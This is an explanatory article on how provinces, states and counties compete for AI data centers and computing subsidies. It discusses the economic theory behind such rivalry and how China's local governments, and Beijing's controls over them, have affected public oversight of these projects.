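# Subnational competition in AI infrastructure and its effect on oversight capacity

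## How places compete for data centers, and what oversight capacity means

Subnational competition in AI infrastructure is the rivalry among provinces, states, counties and cities to host the data centers and companies behind artificial intelligence (AI). Officials bid with subsidies, cheap electricity, fast permits and light rules. Member states of the European Union compete in much the same way under common rules, since a company can build in one of them and sell in all of them. Competing governments are often also responsible for overseeing the projects they attract, including their cost to the public, their effects on air, water and the power grid, and, in some places, the AI models themselves. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether rivalry makes governments better or worse at such work, and most of the relevant theories are decades older than the AI boom.

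An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers with specialized chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Companies use these computers to train AI models, by adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve, and to run the finished models for customers. Nearly all the electricity the site uses becomes heat, so it also needs cooling, often with water. Engineers measure a site's size in megawatts. A 100-megawatt campus running around the clock uses roughly as much electricity as 80,000 American homes.

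The host can collect property tax on the buildings and equipment, and local firms get construction work for a year or two. Officials also value the prestige, because voters reward them for attracting a big company. In return, the host takes on the power demand, water use and noise, and loses whatever revenue it gave up to win the project. In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, an inventory of 2,191 projects, Miklian (2026) judged the local gains in jobs and taxes to be "typically slim". The gains and burdens also tend to fall on different people. Miklian draws on an older idea from urban sociology, the "growth machine", in which landowners and developers profit from more intensive use of land while the wider population bears much of the burden.

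Miklian also found data centers much more "fungible" than most large projects, meaning that one site will do nearly as well as another. A data center needs land, power, cooling and a fiber-optic cable, but not the nearby suppliers and large workforce that a car plant needs. Because its output travels over the cable, a model can be trained a thousand miles from its users. A developer can therefore negotiate with several counties at once and tell each about the others. But sites with a lot of spare electricity are hard to find, so a place that has one has more bargaining power than its officials may realize.

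### What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity is a public body's ability to oversee an activity. It has four parts, each with a sign that an outsider can check:

- Information is what the body knows about the project. The sign to look for is whether the operator's name and the expected power and water use are in the public file before the vote.
- Legal authority is the power to demand, to set conditions and to forbid. Here the sign is a rule in force that an official can cite when asking for a document or turning down a permit.
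- Staff and expertise show in filled and funded posts: an engineer on the payroll, say, who can check the developer's own forecast of electricity demand.
- Leverage is the ability to refuse or punish credibly. It shows in the record, as a refusal that held, or a fine or subsidy repayment that the company actually paid.

An oversight body can be strong in one aspect of capacity and very weak in another. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared AI policy in seven countries and the European Union, distinguishing the text of a policy from its effects. They point out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules. Agencies also need staff who can test an AI system before use and monitor it afterwards, and funding that continues after the strategy is launched.

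Competition can in principle damage any of the four parts of oversight capacity. Officials withhold information when they negotiate confidentially and give up authority when they waive a review. A tax break may shrink the budget that pays the inspectors, and a developer's threat to go elsewhere reduces officials' leverage. But each part can also be weak for reasons unrelated to competition. A rural county with one part-time planner lacked expertise before any developer approached it. Attributing a weakness to competition requires evidence that officials gave something up, or left it unused, to win or keep a project.

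Site oversight is control of a data center's public costs and physical effects: subsidies, electricity, air, water, noise and land. AI-system oversight is control of the models a company trains or offers, through testing, reporting, rules about incidents and enforcement. Different officials usually do the two jobs. A county planning board has no say over how a chatbot behaves, even if the county hosts the computers, because authority over a model normally depends on where the company is legally based or where it sells.

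Data centers still matter to the oversight of AI systems. To train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a company keeps many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. That takes identifiable buildings, a large grid connection or a row of generators, and chips that only a few manufacturers can make. A finished model, however, is a file that anyone with access can copy and send abroad in an afternoon. A government that wants to know who could be training a frontier model therefore has a reason to start with the buildings. But an application for grid power lists megawatts, not what the machines compute, and Prabhakar and colleagues found that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of private AI clusters or show how fully companies use them. They also mention that a government with substantial computing power of its own can support independent testing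 directly.

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity, or part of it, where the rules or their enforcement are weaker. Companies can do this without any government changing its rules. AI activities are easy to split up because the chips can be in one state, the headquarters in a second and the customers in a third. In a race to the bottom, governments react by lowering taxes or standards to compete with each other, and all end up worse off than if none had done so. Pre-emption occurs when a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to make rules on a subject, and it can happen to a council that has never competed for anything. American states have pre-empted more as towns have tried more policies of their own, according to research that Miklian reviews.

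### The case for rivalry

The classic argument that competition disciplines governments comes from the American economist Charles Tiebout. Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had concluded that no market could settle how much to spend on public goods, because people who hope to enjoy a service without paying for it will understate how much they want it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that something like a market exists for local services. A family about to leave the city compares the schools, parks, police and taxes of the suburbs, and its choice reveals its preference. Towns that offer poor services for the taxes they charge lose residents. Tiebout adds in a footnote that a city manager who cannot keep costs down to those of similar communities "will find himself out of a job", especially since other towns' costs are public and easy to compare. *Are Economic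 Developers Still Held Hostage to the Mobility of Capital?*, an article from C2ER, an American association of economic development researchers, traces the theoretical rationale for present-day "business climate" programs to Tiebout.

Tiebout listed seven assumptions. Residents are fully mobile, know how towns differ, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they can live. Public services in one town neither help nor harm other towns. Each town has an ideal size, fixed by something scarce such as the length of its beach, and towns below that size try to attract residents while those above it try to lose them. Tiebout knew these assumptions were strong, and conceded that a town suffers if its neighbor has inadequate law enforcement. Where such spillovers are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated". Bewley (1981), in *A Critique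 of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, was harsher. He worked out a rigorous version in which competition leads to an efficient outcome, but only under assumptions so special that local public goods become "essentially private". When he relaxed them, he could construct examples with no stable outcome and others with an inefficient one.

Data centers fit the theory badly. The party that moves is a company, and it usually wants the opposite of what the neighbors want from a noise ordinance. Exhaust and grid costs cross county lines. The footnote about the city manager also depends on the public record. When a county and a developer agree on secret terms, voters in neighboring counties can't compare those terms with their own.

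The other argument for leaving decisions to local governments is that they can fit policies to local conditions and experiment with new ones. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) makes the economic case for decentralization as a way to adapt public outputs "to local tastes and circumstances". For example, a county on a shrinking aquifer should not have the same cooling-water rule as a county on a large river. The argument for experimentation goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 Supreme Court opinion that a state may serve as a "laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) traces the idea from Brandeis through American case law to Oates's earlier work on fiscal federalism.

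Unlike laboratories, though, local governments have little reason to publish their results. A successful experiment is useful to every government, but the one that runs it counts only its own benefit and so experiments too little. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, calls this a learning externality. In his model, central control yields more innovation when local governments are alike or very numerous, while decentralization may do better when there are several different policies to try. The argument does suggest that many overseers could be stronger than one if they copy what works. Miklian notes that a council can borrow another council's ordinance, which saves a town without specialist staff much of the work.

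### Mobile capital and the fear of losing it

Tiebout's residents shop for services. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, asked what happens when the thing that moves is capital. They imagined a country of identical jurisdictions with a fixed total stock of capital, which flows to wherever it earns the most after tax. Each jurisdiction pays for public services with a tax T on every unit of capital and a head tax, a flat sum per resident. The head tax drives nothing away. The capital tax seems to, because firms invest only up to the point where the last unit of capital earns its cost plus the tax, so a local government that raises T alone expects its capital stock K to shrink. Write φ for the capital it expects to lose per unit of extra tax. If the head tax cannot cover the whole bill, the government stops adding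 services when

value to residents of one more dollar of services = 1 / (1 − Tφ/K) dollars.

The right-hand side is greater than one. If Tφ/K is 0.2, for example, officials turn down any service worth less than $1.25 per dollar spent, although their residents would gain from any service worth more than $1.00.

What makes the result odd is that the fear comes true for nobody. Every jurisdiction is in the same position and sets the same tax, the national stock of capital is fixed, and so no capital moves. Its owners simply earn less after tax. All the jurisdictions could have had better services, and each held back for fear of a flight that would not have happened if they had moved together. (With services that go to business instead of residents, the authors get the same result if local governments rely wholly on the capital tax, but there are in-between cases that can go the other way.)

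Zodrow and Mieszkowski wrote about the amount of public services, not the strictness of rules, but an inspectorate is a public service, so their logic applies fairly well to its budget. Their assumption of a fixed national stock of capital fits less well. If every American county taxed servers heavily, some investment might go abroad or never take place, in which case caution about taxes would be partly justified.

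In *City Limits*, the political scientist Paul Peterson (1981) criticized scholars for treating cities as small nation-states. Unlike nations, cities cannot control imports, issue currency or keep outsiders from entering their territory, so "City politics is limited politics." Because people and capital can leave, city governments tend to put economic productivity first. They favor developmental policy, which strengthens the local economy, and avoid redistributive policy, which taxes those who can leave to benefit those who cannot. Ordinary political bargaining survives mainly over policies whose economic effects are neutral. On this account, city governments have a reason to resist a demanding review of a data center, because it burdens a developmental project. Peterson also wrote that ignoring a city's internal politics altogether would be as misleading as looking at nothing else. But his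 account presupposes a city government that wants the investment.

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that bargaining power shifts to the host country once a multinational company has invested. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out his argument. Before it invests, the company can choose among countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Afterwards the original bargain "obsolesces", because the company cannot move its mine or oil field and the host can raise taxes, add conditions or, in the extreme, expropriate. If this held for data centers, a county could give up oversight at the start and recover it later.

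Vernon's model fit the nationalizations of mines and oil fields around 1970, but Eden and colleagues report that companies kept their bargaining power in most later case studies. In the Mexican car industry, the government was strongest at the moment of entry, when foreign manufacturers badly wanted access to the market. Once the manufacturers had local suppliers and partners, and still had new technology to offer, they gained the advantage. Eden and colleagues would keep Vernon's framework but treat it as a series of bargains in which the advantage can shift either way. They add that formal bargaining over entry now takes place mostly at the local level, in "locational tournaments" between cities.

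A data center has features of both a mine and a car factory. The building and substation stay in place, but the chips wear out or become outdated within several years, and a company that holds land for a second and third phase can make each phase depend on how well the host treats the company. Miklian notes that permits also establish rights under the rules in force on the day officials issue them. A host that wants the option of stricter rules later therefore has to write it into the first agreement, when Vernon expected the host's bargaining position to be weakest.

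### Promotion as the prize

In all these theories, the pressure on officials comes from residents or from capital. In China it also comes from the Communist Party, which appoints provincial leaders and decides whom to promote. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, followed the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. The better a province's economy did, the more likely its leader was to be promoted and the less likely to lose the post. Average performance over the whole term mattered more than any single year. Later scholars called this the promotion tournament. It gives officials a personal reason to attract visible investments, apart from any benefit to the region. Fang, Li and Wu, in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*, warn that because regional economies affect one another, leaders who compete on their own region's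 results may misallocate resources for the country as a whole.

How much the promotion tournament explains is in dispute. Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, found that attempts to confirm it had failed more often than they had succeeded. They also objected that most of these studies tested whether good performers rise, which does not prove that officials work harder in order to rise, since officials can also cultivate patrons or pay bribes. They instead tested whether the promotion odds of Party secretaries in prefecture-level cities, the tier below the province, affected how much of the budget they steered toward growth (2000 to 2006) or how much they borrowed for infrastructure (2006 to 2015). Neither the number of openings nor a secretary's personal advantages had a significant effect. This does not contradict Li and Zhou,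 whose result concerned whom the Party promotes and who, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge, never claimed to have found local leaders' main motive. But it does mean that attributing a Chinese city's pursuit of a computing center to promotion incentives requires separate evidence.

### Two counties and one project

An invented example shows when this kind of rivalry destroys oversight and when it does not. Two counties want the same data center, which would bring its host V in tax revenue. Without review, the project does harm worth 4 to the host. A review costs the host 1 and removes the harm. If both counties have the same policy, each has a 50 percent chance of winning the project. If only one waives review, it wins 90 percent of the time. A county's expected gain is its chance of winning times its net gain from hosting, which is V − 1 with review and V − 4 without.

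| This county | The rival | Expected gain, V = 10 | V = 5 | V = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reviews | reviews | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| waives | reviews | 5.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| reviews | waives | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| waives | waives | 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With V = 10, a county does better by waiving review whatever its rival does. It gets 5.4 instead of 4.5 if the rival reviews, and 3 instead of 0.9 if the rival waives. Both counties therefore waive and get 3 each, though they would get 4.5 each if both reviewed. This is a race to the bottom that neither county can stop alone.

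With V = 5, there are two stable outcomes. If both counties review, each gets 2, and a county that waived review alone would get 0.9. If both waive, each gets 0.5, and a county that reviewed alone would get 0.4. Which outcome occurs depends on what each county's officials expect the other county to do. A public promise by both to keep review could hold without enforcement, but a rumor that one county had already waived it could lead the other to do the same.

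With V = 3, reviewing is always better, because an unreviewed project loses the host money and waiving review only makes a county more likely to take that loss. No county waives review when V is below 4.75, and every county does when V is above 7.75.

The result also depends on the other numbers. If half the harm drifts to a third county downwind, the host bears a harm of 2 instead of 4, and waiving becomes the better choice in every case at V = 5. This is a small example of the spillovers that worried Tiebout. If instead companies care less about review than officials imagine, and waiving raises the odds only from 50 to 55 percent, then reviewing is always better, even at V = 10 (4.5 against 3.3, and 4.05 against 3). This second possibility is plausible, since state and local governments have often paid incentives for locations that firms had already chosen.

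A state government can also decide for the counties whether to review a project. If it requires review at V = 10, both counties gain. If it forbids review at V = 3 and also bars them from refusing the project, it imposes a loss that competition between them would not have caused.

With the harm, the cost and the odds held fixed, the race depends on V, the value placed on winning the project, so it matters whose interests V includes. For a provincial leader in China, V may include a promotion. For an American county commissioner, it may include a ribbon-cutting before the next election, and for the family across the road, it may be close to zero or negative. Miklian similarly argues that a threat to build elsewhere works on officials who want the investment but loses its force where residents would be glad to see the developer go, as voters in many American towns and counties have recently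 shown they would.

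## China: computing centers, compute vouchers and Beijing's controls

Chinese provinces, cities and counties have competed since about 2022 to build data centers, and since 2023 to pay part of AI companies' computing bills as well. The central government encouraged the building, then tried to restrain it when many of the new centers found few customers. Chinese officials use the term intelligent computing center for a data center equipped with AI chips. A local government often promotes such a center, helps pay for it and owns the firm that runs it, so the overseer that matters most is in Beijing: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. (AI models go through a separate safety filing.)

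### Why local governments build

In February 2022 the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan to move computing work from the crowded coast to the interior. It named eight regions as national hubs. Four of them, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, have cheap land and power. The other four cover the urban regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu-Chongqing. Interior centers would take jobs that can wait, such as training a model or storing backups, while centers near the big cities would serve users who need an immediate answer.

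Power is much cheaper in western China than in parts of the east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, a 2026 article from an Australian think tank, gives prices for small-scale solar power as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. At those prices, a 100-megawatt campus running all year would save about 210 million yuan (roughly $30 million) by locating in the west, although a real bill also includes grid charges and power from other sources. Western provinces also have wind and solar power that they can't sell but that nearby data centers can use. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the largest computing clusters are in the regions where grid operators most often order wind and solar farms to cut their output.

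Provinces also compete for hub status. According to China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026), hubs get investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure but have to meet strict targets for utilization and clean power. In principle, this competition strengthens oversight because provinces accept checks to win. Shaanxi, which had cheap electricity but was not a hub, built first instead. The Strategist reports that it built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks, with subsidies, in a bid to win hub status.

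Local officials are also held responsible for economic growth, and the older sources of growth are failing. Sales of land-use rights used to bring in much of the money that cities controlled themselves, but revenue from them fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 4.9 trillion in 2024, according to the finance ministry. Investment in infrastructure, property and manufacturing fell in the first half of 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A computing center does little to replace land revenue, but buying servers counts as investment in the year of the purchase, even if nobody rents them afterwards. The official who approves the purchase therefore gets the credit early and can leave the risk to a successor. In July 2025, President Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop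 AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and warned against officials who invest in haste and are gone when the debts appear.

The Strategist adds that western officials hoped to improve their political standing. Research on the promotion tournament is mixed, so that motive needs better evidence than the article offers. Interviews in *Liaowang*, a magazine of the official Xinhua news agency, suggest a simpler motive, the fear of being left behind. For *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上?* (roughly, "Following blindly for fear of falling behind, building even without much demand?"), Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026) talked to officials in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai. Those officials knew that they should develop AI within their means, but they saw nearby cities raise their subsidies and build on a larger scale.

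### Public money at each stage

Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese AI data centers had received over $100 billion in state support since 2021, and that the vast majority had received some, according to Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips*. Reuters also added up government procurement documents for computing centers, in a report Malay Mail carried in July 2025, and found 2.4 billion yuan in 2023, 24.7 billion in 2024 and 12.4 billion so far in 2025, or between five and six billion dollars in total. The two totals cover different periods and probably different kinds of spending, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the support leaves no tender document, which would make it hard for an outsider, or an official in Beijing, to add up.

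One such route is the guidance fund, a government-backed fund that takes stakes in companies in the hope that private investors will follow. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, set up a fund of 2 billion yuan and has paid out 1.085 billion, with priority for power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). The city also offers computing subsidies and rebates on electricity bills. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has a 3-billion-yuan fund for computing, AI and related industries. Lian (2026) reports that the city also sets aside 128 million yuan a year in direct support, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for "model vouchers", which subsidize the use of AI models.

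State-owned firms bear much of the cost. The head of one told Wang and colleagues that its computing center existed largely to help the local government attract companies. The government wanted to offer computing at lower prices than private operators would accept, so a state firm had to supply it. All the subsidies went to the center's customers, and the center covered its running costs but not the depreciation of its servers. Such losses build up in the firm's accounts rather than appearing in the government's subsidy budget, and may stay out of public view until the servers need replacing.

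Guizhou, an early favorite for data centers, has gained little from its subsidies. The Strategist reports that the province has not profited from its expansion, ranks 22nd in regional GDP and has had corruption cases in its big-data industry. The article also points to the province's high debts, though Guizhou borrowed heavily for roads and bridges before the AI boom. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) is milder, reporting that local people see better jobs and infrastructure but researchers consider the economic benefits limited.

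### What the overbuilding figures measure

The most widely repeated count is of more than 500 data center projects announced and at least 150 finished by the end of 2024. AIwire (2025) and TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* both take it from a March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article, and TechRadar mentions that the numbers came from state-affiliated sources. The figures cover projects rather than chips or megawatts, so a hall with a few hundred chips counts the same as a campus with ten thousand. The gap between the two figures also doesn't show how many projects failed, because a project announced in 2024 could easily have still been under construction at the end of the year.

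*MIT Technology Review* also repeated a claim from Chinese media that up to 80 percent of newly built capacity stood idle. That figure is an upper bound, and the original reports may have described something narrower. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites an April 2025 Chinese newspaper headline about an 80 percent idle rate for "some domestic chips", and the headline ends in a question mark.

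The estimate that centers ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity is somewhat better. Reuters got it in mid-2025 from four unnamed sources, who were estimating for the whole sector. The Commission more cautiously put rates "at some AI compute centers" below 30 percent. Neither explains how the rate was calculated, which can change the result a lot. Suppose a center has 1,000 chips, customers rent 600 of them, and the rented chips are busy half the time. Its utilization rate is 60 percent if the owner counts rented chips and 30 percent if an engineer measures the work done. The central government wants at least 60 percent, so this center would meet the target only under the first definition.

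A third definition is the share of server racks in operation. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had built 720,000 racks by October 2026 and were operating 460,000 of them, or 64 percent. A rack that is powered on may still be doing very little computing.

Reuters also counted 11 cancelled projects in the procurement documents for 2023 and over 100 in the 18 months before July 2025, about a sixfold rise in the yearly rate. Spending rose even faster, so cancellations per billion yuan of procurement fell from roughly 4.6 in 2023 to 2.7 afterwards. It would be better to compare cancellations with the number of tenders than with their value. But since there were many more projects to cancel, these figures don't clearly show that local governments became more likely to cancel a project.

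### The voucher race

A compute voucher pays part of the bill when a company rents computing power. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a development zone in the south of the capital, offers companies 30 percent of what they spent on renting AI chips, up to 20 million yuan a year, according to *经开区2026年上半年"算力券"办事指南*, its guide for applicants in the first half of 2026. A company reaches the cap with a bill of about 67 million yuan. It applies after paying for the rental, and must submit the contract, tax invoices, settlement statements and proof of the bank payment. It must also operate from fixed premises inside the zone and rent from an unrelated supplier.

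Without the rule about suppliers, people who owned both the buyer and the seller could invoice themselves for 10 million yuan of computing, return the payment to the buyer and collect 3 million yuan of public money.

Wang and colleagues found that voucher programs differ widely between cities. One southern city offers up to 10 million yuan per company per year, while a provincial capital in the northeast offers at most 1 million. Some leading cities in the Yangtze River Delta cover up to 50 percent of the bill. In some places companies can also combine subsidies from different levels of government. If a city covered 50 percent and a district another 20, for example, a company would pay only 30 percent of the price, so it could gain from renting computing that it wouldn't consider worth the full price. Most of the vouchers come from places with healthy budgets, which favors cities that already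 have an AI industry. Hohhot budgets 50 million yuan a year for vouchers, while the Beijing zone alone sets aside 100 million.

One manufacturing city in the delta had little local demand for computing but copied its neighbors' vouchers anyway, and could not give all of them away. Another place built a large computing center although local companies needed less than a third of its capacity. This resembles Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, in which each government acts out of fear of losing capital, except that here the fear raises spending instead of lowering it. Whether vouchers move companies is uncertain. The owner of a Jiangsu software firm told the magazine that Shanghai had offered computing subsidies and also found partners for the firm, which set up a new company there with them. A chip-design software firm moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai in early 2026, but its deputy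 manager said it moved for the industry around Shanghai and the chance to test products there, which mattered more than computing policy.

The vouchers also attract companies that want only the subsidy. One official told *Liaowang* that some companies open a branch just to collect it, and that in the rush to attract investment it is hard to judge whether they can help local industry. An official in another city described AI companies that took subsidies and then failed or disappeared, leaving few assets to recover. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese investment-promotion website, describes "shell subsidiaries" whose technology and staff remain elsewhere, and claims that local governments lowered their checks on recipients, "whether intentionally or not".

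If that claim is true, it is a direct case of competition weakening oversight. But the commentary gives no example of a check that officials dropped, and the *Liaowang* interviews are about judgment under pressure, not relaxed rules. The Beijing zone pays one of the largest subsidies and asks for a lot of paperwork. The paperwork proves that a company rented the chips and paid for them, but not that the company will still be there in three years, which officials find hard to judge.

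### Two ways around the central limits

By early 2026 the central government had set conditions for local governments and state-owned firms that wanted to build computing centers. It did this partly through what Chinese officials call window guidance, which means informal, often unpublished instructions from regulators that officials are supposed to follow even though they are not law. Wang and colleagues describe two ways local governments got around the conditions.

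In the first, a private company takes the lead:

1. A local government wants a computing center, but the conditions apply to governments and state-owned firms.
2. A private company puts the center together, building part of the capacity and leasing the rest.
3. The company also takes on part of the government's work of attracting AI businesses.

This leaves the planner without legal authority to object, because the limits depend on who builds, and on paper the builder is now a private company. The planner also loses some information, because the project file shows a private investment but not the public purpose behind it.

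The second way is for a state-owned firm to buy servers without building a center:

1. The firm buys servers and other equipment but does not itself construct a computing center.
2. It rents the computing power to small local companies.
3. The government can then advertise local computing, and the firm keeps the chips as an asset.

The main loss here is information. A planner who counts capacity from applications for new centers will miss these servers and miscalculate the region's utilization rate. There is also no construction project to approve or refuse, and withholding a grid connection would not help if the servers are in a building that already has one.

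The head of a state-owned firm in eastern China said openly that the purpose was to get around window guidance. The same manager said that buying servers also puts less strain on the firm's cash flow, so rivalry was not the only motive. This is still fairly strong evidence that competition weakened the central planner's control, because Wang and colleagues trace both methods to the drive to attract investment and the manager acknowledged the evasion. The magazine does not report how many places do this.

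### A shortage beside idle machines

Demand for computing has grown very fast. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per day in early 2024 and over 140 trillion per day in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the country's AI computing capacity also grew, rising 177 percent in a year to 2,185 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) in June 2026. Yet local computing centers struggled to find customers, even though AI companies had trouble getting suitable chips.

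The size of the centers is part of the explanation. The chips that train a large model exchange results many times a second, which works only if they are in one place with very fast connections, so twenty centers with 500 chips each can't do the job of one center with 10,000. The Commission describes some of the local centers as too small and too dispersed for AI companies' needs.

The chips are another problem. Some centers have old Nvidia models and others have Chinese chips that users find unreliable. Customers cannot easily move work between the two because programs for Nvidia chips rely on Nvidia's software, CUDA, while Huawei's chips need a different system called CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* says the two cannot be combined in a single seamless cloud. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report by CAICT, a think tank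 under the industry ministry, is less absolute but warns that a company moving a model between makers' chips may have to rewrite a great deal of code.

National industrial policy and American export controls, as well as rivalry between cities, shaped China's computing centers. investingLive's *China stipulates that state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips* (2025) relays a November 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had ordered new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Centers less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed. American export controls had already limited which chips a Chinese city could buy.

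Distance also delays data traffic to western centers. A signal in a fiber-optic cable covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a center 2,000 kilometers away adds 20 milliseconds to each round trip, plus equipment delays. When the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, it aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many western centers had missed the target. According to The Strategist, remote regions also lacked fiber-optic cables, and operators had to spend more on transmission. Delay is a serious problem for cloud gaming or the control of factory machines, but another 20 milliseconds hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. Delay therefore probably explains less of the idle AI capacity than chips and cluster size do. Inner Mongolia is also much better placed than the far west,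 with a delay of no more than 5 milliseconds to Beijing.

Finally, demand is shifting from training models to running them. According to CAICT, training accounted for more than 70 percent of demand, but running finished models will account for over 70 percent in future. Companies run models in many places at once, close to their users, which gives cities a reasonable argument for local centers. Wang and colleagues note that companies building specialized models for a single industry often want computing with little delay, though being nearby does not help a center that has the wrong chips.

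### Waste or foresight

Some of the early building now looks farsighted. Land, substations and grid connections take years to arrange and last for decades, and places that had them in 2024 could install chips quickly when demand took off. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363 exaflops in August 2026. Ma mentions an estimate that the largest American technology companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, and suggests that Chinese companies could spend less because they also relied on state-backed centers. If so, some of the city spending that looked wasteful saved technology companies money.

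Chips lose value faster than substations. Companies usually write them off over four or five years, and a new generation arrives about every two. If a center bought servers for 100 million yuan in 2023 and writes them off over five years, it loses 20 million yuan of value a year whether or not anyone uses them. At 25 percent utilization, each hour of useful work carries four times as much depreciation as it would at full use. By the time demand caught up in 2026, more than half of the servers' accounting life was over, and customers wanted newer chips.

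Whether the investment paid off depends on what a place bought. A hub that prepared land and power before 2024 probably did well, whereas a small city that filled a hall with chips in the same period probably lost most of its money. In 2025 a project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments had built without considering real demand because they expected governments and state-owned firms to become the customers. A later rise in token use may have rescued some of those projects, but that doesn't prove that the decisions to build them were sound or that anyone had checked them.

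### Beijing's controls

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of computing centers in early 2025. According to Reuters, it tightened the review of projects planned after March 20 of that year and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. To pass, a project would need a customer's agreement to buy computing power and a minimum utilization rate. This test was sensible because a signed agreement is much harder to fabricate than a demand forecast. The central government also restated that data centers should reach at least 60 percent utilization, and The Strategist reports a further rule against new large centers in cities where existing ones run below 50 percent. Both percentages leave a lot of room for interpretation, as the example of the 1,000 chips showed.

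The State Council, China's cabinet, regulates the subsidies separately through the Fair Competition Review Regulations, in force since August 2024. Officials who draft an economic policy must have it reviewed before they issue it. Unless it has a basis in national law or the State Council's approval, the policy may not give particular companies subsidies or tax breaks, or force outside companies, openly or in disguise, to invest or open a branch locally.

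It is unclear how much this restrains vouchers. A voucher open to every company in a zone, and only to them, is hard to call selective, but it gives outside companies a reason to open a branch there, which is close to what the regulations forbid. Officials can also invoke an exception for policies that promote scientific and technological progress, provided that no less restrictive measure would work and that they set a time limit. When a city government plans to issue the policy, its own market regulator does the review, which is a structural weakness because the regulator's superiors want the voucher. Wang and colleagues discuss the voucher race at length but mention no voucher that a review stopped.

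Beijing's most ambitious response is a national computing network that would let customers anywhere rent idle capacity. The industry ministry's 2025 action plan, which CAICT summarizes, calls for common standards and connections among the leading public suppliers by 2026, and for basic nationwide connection by 2028. The network has one national node with regional and industry nodes below it. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), the national node issues a unique identifier for each computing resource, and all nodes follow the same technical standards and trading rules. In CAICT's design, the identifier also lists the type of chip, its specifications and its current load, so customers can search for what they need, and the network sends each job to a center with free capacity.

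For oversight, the reports on load may be more valuable than the trading, because they let planners see how busy a center is without relying on the owner's figure. By September 2026 the national platform was connecting platforms across 31 provincial-level regions and had collected billions of monitoring records, according to China Daily. But participation is at least partly voluntary. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) invites suppliers to become partners, who promise to connect to the city's platform and report the type and scale of their computing power. A firm that bought servers quietly to avoid central limits has little reason to sign up.

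Some evidence suggests that the network raises utilization. An executive at the company that runs its core node in Zhengzhou said that scheduling work across centers had raised utilization from under 50 percent to full load, according to *织就算力一张网* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article whose title means roughly "weaving computing power into one network". But the executive's company sells the service, and the figure covers only centers already on the network. Scheduling can put good chips to use when they would otherwise be idle, but it can't enlarge small clusters or upgrade old chips.

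In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a five-year plan worth $295 billion for a nationwide network of data centers. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan's target of 80 percent domestic technology. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the sum to January 2025, when officials presented the NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* and predicted that the work would bring in roughly 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. A prediction of total investment gives Beijing much less control than a budget would, because a ministry can withhold its own money from a badly planned project but cannot withhold a city's.

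The strictest controls became known in the summer of 2026. According to the Commission, the NDRC and two other agencies barred local governments and state-owned firms from building small data centers, meaning those below 300 million yuan, 1,000 racks and 2,500 kilowatts. Medium-sized projects need prior approval, and large ones may be built only in the national hubs. Projects outside the hubs lose subsidies and access to the grid, and a developer that misreports a project's size may not file a new one for three years.

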